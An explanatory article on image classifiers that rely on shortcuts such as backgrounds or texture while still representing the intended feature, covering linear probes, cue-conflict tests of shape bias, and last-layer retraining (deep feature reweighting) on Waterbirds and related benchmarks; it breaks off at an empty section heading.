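# Classifiers that use a shortcut but still represent the intended feature

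## What it means to represent a feature without relying on it

An image classifier is a program that labels photographs, for example as "waterbird" or "elephant". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. These examples don't determine which property of the picture the label refers to. If nearly every waterbird in the training photographs stands in front of water, a network can reach high accuracy by sorting either the birds or the backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects several similar cases from earlier work. Most butterflies in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, appear with flowers, and most tench (a freshwater fish) appear in the hands of an angler. Networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays turned out to rely on metal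 tokens specific to particular hospitals.

The *intended feature* is the property that the designers wanted the classifier to use, here the bird. A *shortcut* is a property that predicts the label in training but not in general, here the background. Many papers call them the "core feature" and the "spurious feature". A classifier that uses the shortcut fails on a duck in a forest, but it may still have learned about ducks, because a network can compute a property of its input that has little or no effect on the label it predicts.

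### The representation and the last layer

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. Everything up to the final step maps an image x to a vector φ(x), the *representation*. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, this vector has 2,048 entries. The *last layer* is a linear map from the vector to a score. With two classes it is

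score(x) = w·φ(x) + b,

where w holds one weight for each entry of φ(x) and b is a constant. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. With more classes the last layer computes one score per class and the highest wins.

*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts φ, w and b together to minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ), where ℓ penalises poor predictions of the label yᵢ. Because the loss is an average, a rare kind of image contributes little to it.

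A classifier may rely on a shortcut because its representation lacks the intended feature, or because w gives the shortcut more weight even though the representation contains the intended feature.

### Waterbirds

The running example here is a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, the waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, and all other species are landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each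 class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

A *group* is the set of all examples that share a label and a shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four. *Mind the GAP* (2024), another paper on uneven groups, gives their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
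| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same training counts with the group names in a different order, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group. That cannot be right, because Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group, with 56 images, as waterbirds on land.

A classifier that went by the background alone would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. On the test set it would get half of the images right, and it would get every image wrong in the two groups where bird and background disagree. For this reason researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way until it fitted every training image, including the 240 in which bird and background disagree. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group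 accuracy 60.0%. (The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the small groups hardly count.)

A worst-group accuracy of 60% is poor for a choice between two labels, but a classifier that ignored the bird would have scored close to zero. The figure also depends heavily on the details of training. It fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, while average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. Worst-group accuracy measures how much harm the shortcut does, but not whether the fault lies in φ or in w.

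### Present, decodable, used

Three claims are easy to confuse: that φ(x) contains information about the bird, that this information can be decoded from φ(x), and that the network uses it.

Information about the bird is *present* if φ(x) and the bird type are statistically dependent, even if that dependence is hard to exploit. Presence alone is very little evidence of what a network has learned, because the raw pixels already contain at least as much information about the bird as any layer does. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, I(bird; φ(x)) ≤ I(bird; x), where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the inequality to language models and derives, under a mild assumption, that their representations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property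 as the original sentence.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use a photograph of a lion to show that information can be present without being easy to use. They print the photograph next to a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person recognize the lion in time to run.

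Information is *decodable* if a classifier of a stated kind can predict it from the network's activations on examples that the classifier was not fitted to. Researchers usually test this with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier fitted to a frozen network's activations on labelled images. Alain and Bengio placed probes along a ResNet-50 and had each predict the ImageNet class. The error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers, because the layers put information already present in the input into a form that a linear classifier can use.

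Whether a probe finds a feature always depends on the kind of probe. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes this explicit by using a theory of "usable" information, defined by what a given family of probes can extract. Linear probes are especially relevant here because the network's last layer is also a linear map. If a linear probe can decode the bird from φ(x), some choice of w and b in that layer would make the network classify by the bird.

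A probe for the bird may detect the background instead if the two are correlated in the probe's own data, so that data needs balanced groups. High accuracy also need not result from training the network. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so an untrained network is a sensible baseline.

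A network *uses* information if changing that information inside the network changes the output. Probes cannot establish this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, attributes the problem to the fact that a researcher fits the probe after the network has been trained, without using the network's own predictions. In an experiment in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), a network sorted pictures of clothing tinted in ten colours. A linear probe could read the colour from the network's activations even when the colours were assigned at random and so did not help with the task.

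A feature's strength in the representation also does not establish whether the classifier relies on it. Lampinen (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features and found that simple or early-learned ones took up more of the representation, even when the network had learned all of them equally well. A shortcut is often simpler than the intended feature, so it may dominate φ(x) for reasons unrelated to its weight in the decision.

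A researcher has to intervene on a network to test whether it uses a feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two main ways to do this: remove the information from the activations and watch the output, or swap the information between two inputs. A change in the output is evidence that the network uses the information, provided the intervention left other information alone. They warn that an unchanged output does not prove the network ignores the information, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

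Researchers use the word "represent" in a strict sense and a weaker one. In the strict sense, which Harding proposed in 2023 and *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property for its task. Kirichenko and colleagues use the weaker sense, writing that a network represents the intended feature when they can decode it. Most of the evidence on shortcuts concerns representation in this weaker sense.

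### An example with two numbers

Suppose a representation has two entries, φ(x) = (c, s). The entry c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and s is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The two agree in 95% of the training images. The last layer has weights (1, 3) and bias b = 0, so the score is c + 3s.

When bird and background agree, the score is +4 or −4 and the predicted label is right. When they disagree, s = −c, so the score is c − 3c = −2c and the predicted label is wrong. Training accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 0%. Yet a probe with weights (1, 0) decodes c without error.

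Compare a network with the same representation and the score 3s. It gives the same label as c + 3s to every image with a land or water background, so the two have the same accuracy in all four groups. They come apart on a neutral background, where s = 0. The scores for a waterbird (c = +1) are:

| Background | c + 3s | 3s | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (s = +1) | +4, right | +3, right | +1, right |
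| Land (s = −1) | −2, wrong | −3, wrong | +1, right |
| Neutral (s = 0) | +1, right | 0, chance | +1, right |

In the network with score c + 3s, the bird is an *outweighed feature*, meaning that it affects the output but the shortcut determines the prediction when the two conflict. In the network with score 3s, it is an *ignored feature*, meaning that it can be decoded but doesn't affect the output. Last-layer weights of (1, 0), shown in the last column, repair both networks. A successful repair of the last layer is therefore evidence that the bird was decodable, but not that the old last layer used it.

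The example also shows why a test of whether a network uses a feature should measure scores as well as labels. Deleting c from c + 3s leaves 3s. On images with a land or water background, this moves every score by one but changes no label, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy on these images would conclude that the network did not use the bird.

The first formula approximately describes real networks trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a trained network's class scores for a composite image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. They also ran the neutral-background test, with birds on uniform grey. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual mixture, in which 95% of backgrounds match the bird, rose from 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images to 93.7% on grey. One trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the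 bird rose from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The background had outweighed the bird in the first two networks. It is less clear how much of the networks' ability to recognize birds came from Waterbirds, because all of them started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

Blanking out a shortcut does not always make it neutral. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which serves as the shortcut, and a harder picture below. An all-black top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so the network may still be relying on the shortcut. This is less of a concern on Waterbirds. If the networks had treated the grey background as water, they would have done badly on landbirds, but their accuracy on the worse of the two bird classes was still about 94%.

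### Shape bias

Outside such purpose-built data, the best-known shortcut in image classification is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as ResNet-50.) If a classifier chooses the shape's class n_s times and the texture's class n_t times, its *shape bias* is n_s / (n_s + n_t), ignoring all other answers. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1%, compared with 95.9% for human observers.

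Shape bias measures how often a classifier follows shape rather than texture when the two conflict. On the analogous measure, c + 3s and 3s would both score zero, so a low value doesn't show whether a classifier ignores shape or uses it but gives texture more weight. Later work used probes to look for shape information inside such networks. Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't show how well a classifier recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same value as one which recognises 80% and 20%. Rates as low as the first model's are realistic. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all their classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

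A feature that loses when two cues conflict can also still matter a great deal in ordinary pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they shuffled the image in large patches, which breaks up the overall outline, and only 28% when the patches were small enough to destroy local shape as well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Shuffled images look unlike any training photograph, which may account for part of the drop, but the result makes it unlikely that the network ignores shape altogether.

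### Judging what a network has learned

When a classifier fails on ducks in forests, the right fix depends on whether φ(x) represents the bird. If it doesn't, the network needs further training on different images. If the bird is linearly decodable from φ(x), it is enough to fit a new last layer on balanced data, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR). How the classifier uses the bird also affects its performance in new conditions. On a neutral background, which favours neither label, a classifier in which the background had outweighed the bird starts to perform well, while one that ignores the bird can only guess.

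Neither accuracy on ordinary images nor a probe can distinguish these two cases. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to generate hypotheses for causal tests, and they list evaluating a system's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use. The same caution applies to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Even if a probe detects the intended goal in the agent's activations, that goal may not influence what the agent does.

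## Reading shape out of networks that classify by texture

Before 2018, a common view was that the early layers of convolutional networks detect edges and the later layers combine them into parts and whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this against the hypothesis that such networks rely more on texture than on shape. Networks recognized silhouettes and line drawings much less well than people did, which seemed to support the texture hypothesis. But these pictures also look unlike any training photograph, which could explain the poor recognition equally well. A fairer test needed images that contained both shape and texture cues and still resembled photographs.

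### Making the cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and car. They added 48 texture images, three per category. Animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, and textures for man-made objects were often many copies of the object side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then combined objects with textures to make the 1,280 cue-conflict images, using a style-transfer algorithm that gives one image the local patterns of another while preserving the first image's layout.

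People saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons, after being told there was no right or wrong answer. ResNet-50's shape bias of 22.1% was typical of the networks. The others ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognize.

The ResNet-50 architecture can learn to classify mostly by shape. Geirhos and colleagues made a copy of ImageNet in which the style of a randomly chosen painting replaced each photograph's texture, and a ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet reached a shape bias of 81%. They described this network as having learned a shape-based "representation" and the one trained on ordinary ImageNet as having learned a texture-based one. However, they measured shape bias from the networks' final answers, which can't show whether the texture-based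 network's inner layers lacked shape information or its output just didn't follow it.

### Probing for shape

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for shape information in the inner layers. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 that had standard ImageNet training on central crops, then fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes were logistic regressions, one predicting the shape category of a cue-conflict image and another its texture category. They used 1,200 images, leaving out the 80 in which shape and texture belonged to the same category. Guessing among the 16 categories gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

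| | Probe: shape | Probe: texture | Network's answer: shape | Network's answer: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

The last two columns show how often the network itself named the shape or the texture. These rates correspond to a shape bias of 37.5% for AlexNet and 25.9% for ResNet-50. Both networks named the texture more often than the shape, yet a probe could predict the shape category of most images. A second ResNet-50 in the study, also trained on central crops but not probed, named the shape in 16.3% of the images and had a shape bias of 28.4%.

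The difference between the probe's 66.2% and the network's 15.7% doesn't measure how much shape information ResNet-50 has but doesn't use. The probe was fitted to cue-conflict images with shape labels, so it learned to discount texture. The network was trained only on photographs, in which shape and texture agree, so nothing in its training indicated which to name when they differ. The network also gives only one answer per image, so when it names the texture it can't also name the shape. Shape and texture have separate probes, whose accuracies for ResNet-50 add up to 147%.

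In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the output of the last convolutional stage of a different AlexNet, but used ordinary ImageNet photographs and labels. Its answer matched the shape on 18.2% of the cue-conflict images and the texture on 36.5%. For the complete network, with its three final layers, the figures were 17.5% and 41.2%. A linear classifier can therefore follow texture even at a stage where a probe can recover plenty of shape information. Which feature it follows depends on the data used to fit it, and last-layer retraining exploits this by fitting the same kind of classifier to balanced data.

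### How much shape the probes found

Hermann and colleagues wanted the probes to generalize to new examples of a shape, so they held out some of the original object photographs and texture images. The reported sizes, about 717 images for fitting and 483 for testing, raise a doubt about how strict the test was. Each category has ten object photographs and three texture images. If they held out one of each per category and put every image made from either into the test set, 9/10 × 2/3 = 60% of the images would remain for fitting, which matches the reported sizes.

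In such a split, only about a quarter of the test images would contain a new object photograph, while five-sixths would contain a new texture. The shape probe could do well partly by recognizing a particular photograph of a bear that it had been trained on with another texture. That would still require information that persists when the texture changes, but it is less demanding than recognizing bears in general. It would also bias the comparison against texture, so AlexNet's 77.9% for shape against 65.6% for texture is poor evidence that its convolutional layers contain more information about shape than about texture.

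In a stricter check from the same study, Hermann and colleagues classified each image by whether its five nearest neighbours in activation space matched it in shape, texture, both or neither. They excluded any neighbour that shared a source picture with the image. Using the representation fed to the last layer of a ResNet-50 variant, 60.5% of images were classified as "texture" and 4.3% as "shape". For AlexNet's last convolutional stage, the figures were 12.6% and 10.2%, and most images were classified as "neither".

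Distances in ResNet-50's representation thus mainly reflect texture. A shape probe can still succeed, because it can give a large weight to differences that contribute little to the overall distance. Lampinen's experiments showed a similar imbalance between features that a network had learned equally well. But the nearest-neighbour result makes the evidence for general shape categories in ResNet-50 weaker than the 66.2% figure suggests.

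### Loss of shape information across layers

In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture throughout the convolutional layers, although texture accuracy rose from layer to layer. In the fully connected layers that follow, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, shape accuracy fell while texture accuracy kept rising. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell between the last convolutional block and the pooling step that follows it. Hermann and colleagues take both results to suggest that the networks' classification layers remove shape information.

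The two losses probably have different causes. AlexNet's fully connected layers have trained weights, so they may have learned to discard shape during training on ImageNet. ResNet-50's pooling has no weights, so its loss comes from the architecture, whatever the training data. The last block produces 2,048 activations at each position of a 7 × 7 grid laid over the image, and pooling averages each of them over the 49 positions. This discards where in the image a pattern occurred, and that location is a large part of what distinguishes a shape from a texture.

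Where shape information is lost matters for repairing the network. The 66.2% figure comes from the full grid before pooling, but the last layer of ResNet-50 receives only the 2,048 averages. A new last layer could therefore use only the smaller amount of shape information that remains linearly decodable after pooling. The drop may look larger than it is, because a probe on the grid has 49 times as many inputs.

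### Outlines and categories

A probe for "bear" or "bottle" doesn't show whether a network represents which part of the picture the object occupies. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) defined shape as the object's two-dimensional silhouette, regardless of its category, and measured it in two ways.

The first method estimates how many neurons encode shape. Islam and colleagues rendered each photograph in five textures and paired versions of the same picture that differed in texture. For each neuron i, they computed the correlation ρᵢ between its activations on the two images in a pair. A neuron that encodes shape should keep its value when only the texture changes. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the mutual information between the two values is at least −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²), so a high correlation implies shared information. Pairs of different objects in the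 same texture gave the corresponding measure for texture. The researchers then used a formula to divide the neurons among shape, texture and a remainder.

By this estimate, 349 of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last stage encoded shape and 692 encoded texture. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, 536 encoded shape and 477 encoded texture. This change is more informative than the absolute counts, which are hard to interpret. Islam and colleagues also tested a network that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so cannot register an extended outline, and the method still assigned 276 of its neurons to shape. Most of the 349 may therefore reflect small local contours, or a floor in the method's estimates.

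The second method tests whether a small network can draw the object from frozen activations. Islam and colleagues trained this read-out, which had one or three convolutional layers, on one of two tasks. It had to produce a mask separating object from background, or a map that also gave the category of every pixel. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. With three layers, the scores for ResNet-50 were:

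| Network under the read-out | Mask | Category map |
|---|---|---|
| Random, untrained weights | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels, then frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained together with the read-out | 82.2 | 68.1 |

A network trained only to label whole images thus provided nearly as good an outline as one trained to draw outlines. The untrained network scored 58.0, so much of the mask score needs no learning in the underlying network, and ImageNet training accounts for only about 22 of the 80 points. Because this read-out is more powerful than a linear probe and works on the grid before pooling, its success doesn't mean that the last layer could recover the same outlines.

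Outline and category become available at different depths. These are the scores of a one-layer read-out on each stage of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 44.7 | 52.7 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Category map | 4.6 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 33.9 | 50.9 |

The outline score stops improving after the fourth stage, while the category score keeps rising. Combining stages 2 to 5 raised the mask score to 77.3, so the earlier stages contain outline details that the read-out could not get from the last stage alone.

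Most of this information appears early in training, not as a late refinement of a texture classifier. After 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet, the mask score was 77.1, compared with 79.4 at the end of training. Islam and colleagues report this as 97.1% of the final value, but the untrained network already scored 58.0, so about 89% of the improvement had happened by then. The category map score was 52.9, compared with a final 60.0.

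Read-outs can recover an object's outline from a network without recovering its category. Islam and colleagues tested this on images in which a new texture had replaced the original, so that only shape could reveal the category. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 60.3 for masks but 26.4 for category maps, and the one trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 45.7 and 8.5. In one example, the Stylized-ImageNet network correctly labelled a picture "bird", but the read-outs recovered only part of the bird's silhouette and assigned several other categories to its pixels. A network can thus label a shape correctly from a few telling parts.

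### Later revisions of the texture-bias claim

Researchers dispute what the cue-conflict test measures, but it still shows standard networks favouring texture over shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found, on a new set of small cue-conflict images, that standard vision networks classified mostly by texture and that training with guidance from language shifted them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports that conventional CNNs lean towards texture, while generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, lean towards shape.

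Burgert and colleagues identify three problems with the cue-conflict test. The transferred "textures" also carry colour and pieces of contour, so a network that gives the texture's category may be following local shape. The texture fills the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The second problem measurably affects shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the images with the texture removed from the background. Without further training, the same networks had a higher shape bias on these images, by about as much as training on stylized images had raised it on the original test. Some of the texture bias therefore comes from how much of the image each cue covers.

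When Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time, a ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when they suppressed local shape by shuffling than when they suppressed texture by smoothing. By their measures, the shuffling left about 18% of the shape while the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, which could account for part of the difference. They also chose most of the test pictures from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so results on harder pictures may differ.

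The dependence on local shape varies with training. On images without local shape, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, compared with 28% after basic training. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, kept 76%, the same as people. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24%. Texture matters more in aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing look like repeated patterns. Smoothing it away reduced networks' accuracy much more on these images than on everyday photographs.

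Kim and colleagues rebuilt the test instead. They had 88 people identify the shapes and textures in the old images, and agreement about the textures was low (0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their new images present each cue clearly, using ten categories that people recognize by shape and ten by texture. ImageNet-trained CNNs, choosing among all their classes, identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% on the old images. Kim and colleagues then scored networks by how high they ranked the correct category. On this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

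This doesn't refute the finding that networks follow texture when it conflicts with shape. The new score compares how well a network recognizes each clean cue, and a network could recognize both equally well and still follow texture when the two conflict. The shapes and textures also come from different categories, so the score depends partly on which categories Kim and colleagues chose.

### Vision-language models

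Many newer systems classify images by answering questions about them. In these vision-language models, a language model receives the question along with the output vectors of an image encoder, often a frozen copy of CLIP's. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original cue-conflict images to a range of these models, most of them from 2023 and early 2024. When the models picked from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% and averaged 61.6%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for humans. Much of the difference from ResNet-50 was already present in the encoder, since the CLIP encoder that many of the models share has a shape bias of about 60% on its own.

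These models can be tested for both cues without a probe. Gavrikov and colleagues changed only the wording of the question, using both handwritten prompts and prompts optimized by a language model. In one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while the share of images in which the model named either cue changed little. Because the images stayed the same, the encoder's vectors must have contained enough information about both cues to support either answer, at least for the images on which the answer changed. The automatic search optimized its prompts on the test images, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a typical prompt would achieve.

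The choice between the cues seems to happen mainly in the language model. In the three models where Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect the answer probabilities, one option received nearly all the probability. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, shape and texture were the two most probable options for only 17.7% of the images. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the language model effectively does not use the other cue. The prompting results qualify this conclusion, because a cue with almost no weight under one question can determine the answer under another.

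### What remains of the gap

The revisions weaken the claim about what the networks use more than the claim about what they represent. ImageNet-trained CNNs correctly classify nearly half of Kim and colleagues' clean shapes using their original last layers, without a probe. Shape therefore affects their output, and in the cue-conflict test it is outweighed rather than ignored. So the gap between what a ResNet-50 represents and what it uses is narrower than a shape bias of 22% suggests.

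Its size is unknown. The probes, suppression experiments and clean-shape tests use different images and definitions of shape, and none of them changes the shape information inside a network to see how the answer responds. The probe results also come from the original cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues found that networks' performance on the shape cue in those images correlates with how well they recognize edge drawings, but not silhouettes. The shape that Hermann and colleagues decoded may therefore consist largely of local contours, which Burgert and colleagues believe the networks already rely on.

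Texture is less clearly a shortcut than the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which affects how to interpret the gap. Texture belongs to the object itself, as fur does to a bear, and recognizing bears by their fur works on nearly all photographs. ImageNet's labels don't give shape priority over texture, and they don't determine a correct label for a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Shape is the intended feature here only if people's preference for it is enough to make it so, whereas the label in Waterbirds, waterbird or landbird, depends by construction on the bird alone.

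## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

The intended feature in Waterbirds is clearly the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested in two ways whether networks that rely on the background have also learned about birds. They tested the unchanged network on images with the background removed, and they replaced the network's last layer and tested it on the original images.

### Removing the background

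The grey-background test described earlier belonged to a larger comparison. Besides the networks trained on the 95% mixture and on matching backgrounds only, Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on images in which half of the backgrounds matched the bird, and they tested the network trained on grey backgrounds on ordinary images too. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
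|---|---|---|
| Half of the backgrounds match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on Waterbirds without counterexamples was never penalized for classifying by background alone. It still recognized birds against a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds.

A plain background might make any picture easier to classify. The balanced network's improvement indicates how large this effect is, because the background did not predict the label in its training data. It improved by only 2.8 points on grey backgrounds, compared with 55.6 points for the network trained without counterexamples.

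Scenery can also cause errors in a network that hasn't learned a shortcut. A network trained on birds against grey backgrounds cannot have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on the 95% mixture, probably because scenery was absent from its Waterbirds training and disrupted it at test time. Low worst-group accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a shortcut.

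Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. A network trained only on matching images scored 36.1% on its worst group but 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The original result therefore doesn't depend on backgrounds being easier to learn than birds.

### Logit additivity

The last layer computes scores called *logits*. On Waterbirds, the logit of a full image is close to the sum of the logits of its two parts, the bird on a grey background and the original background without the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues call this *logit additivity*. The full image's logit was correlated with the logits of both parts, but more strongly with the bird's.

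When the background is grey, only the bird's term remains. Accuracy on these images is high, so this term nearly always has the correct sign. The errors on ordinary images therefore come from a larger background term with the opposite sign, which makes the bird an outweighed feature.

If scores are additive, the bird contributes about as much to the score in front of a lake as it does on grey. This rules out a network that sorts by background whenever there is one and uses the bird only when there isn't, since the bird would then have no effect on the score of an ordinary image. The accuracies alone don't rule this out.

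The pooling step before ResNet-50's last layer probably helps make the bird and background scores add. The bird occupies some positions in the image and the background occupies the others, so the average over positions is roughly a sum of two contributions, and a linear last layer preserves that sum. Shape and texture occupy the same positions, so we have less reason to expect their scores to add.

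### The procedure

If the background enters the score as a separate term, new last-layer weights might shrink that term and keep the bird's. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) looks for such weights as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on all the training images. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and compute φ(x) for a set of held-out images with known groups. Rescale each entry of φ(x) to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
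3. Keep every held-out image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random draws, ten times in all, and average the weights.

With labels yᵢ = +1 or −1 and m images in the subset, step 4 minimises

(1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

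The first term penalises scores with the wrong sign. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes many of the weights to exactly zero. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation set, whose smallest groups have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has 532 images. The new layer has 2,048 weights, enough to fit almost any assignment of labels to so few images. Without the penalty, worst-group test accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 87.7%.

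The penalty strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on one half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other, then refitted on the whole set.

Averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the ten classifiers' scores. Averaging also uses images that a single draw would leave out. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, one classifier reached 85% accuracy on the worst group, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

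### Benchmark results

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA the label is whether a person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, because blond men make up only 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI the label is whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The shortcut is negation, because words such as "never" are common in contradictions. In CivilComments the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether it mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The classifier for the text datasets was BERT, a language model, instead of ResNet-50.

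They compared DFR with group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network and continually gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
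| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR did about as well as Group DRO on three of the datasets and 3 points worse on MultiNLI. Group DRO needs group labels for every training example and for the validation data used to choose its settings. DFR needs them only for the validation set, so on Waterbirds it needs 1,199 labelled images instead of 5,994. It also takes much less compute, because it trains the large network once and then fits only a linear classifier.

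Both methods lower the mean accuracy:

| Mean accuracy | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so it can fall when a classifier relies less on the shortcut and misclassifies some examples it could have classified correctly using the shortcut.

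DFR's gain was much smaller on MultiNLI than on CelebA, perhaps partly because the frozen sentence representation lacks information the task requires. Group DRO can change the representation, and it gained only 3 points more than DFR on MultiNLI. Unless Group DRO also fails to improve the representation, the missing information can explain at most a small part of the difference between the datasets.

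### Where the bird information came from

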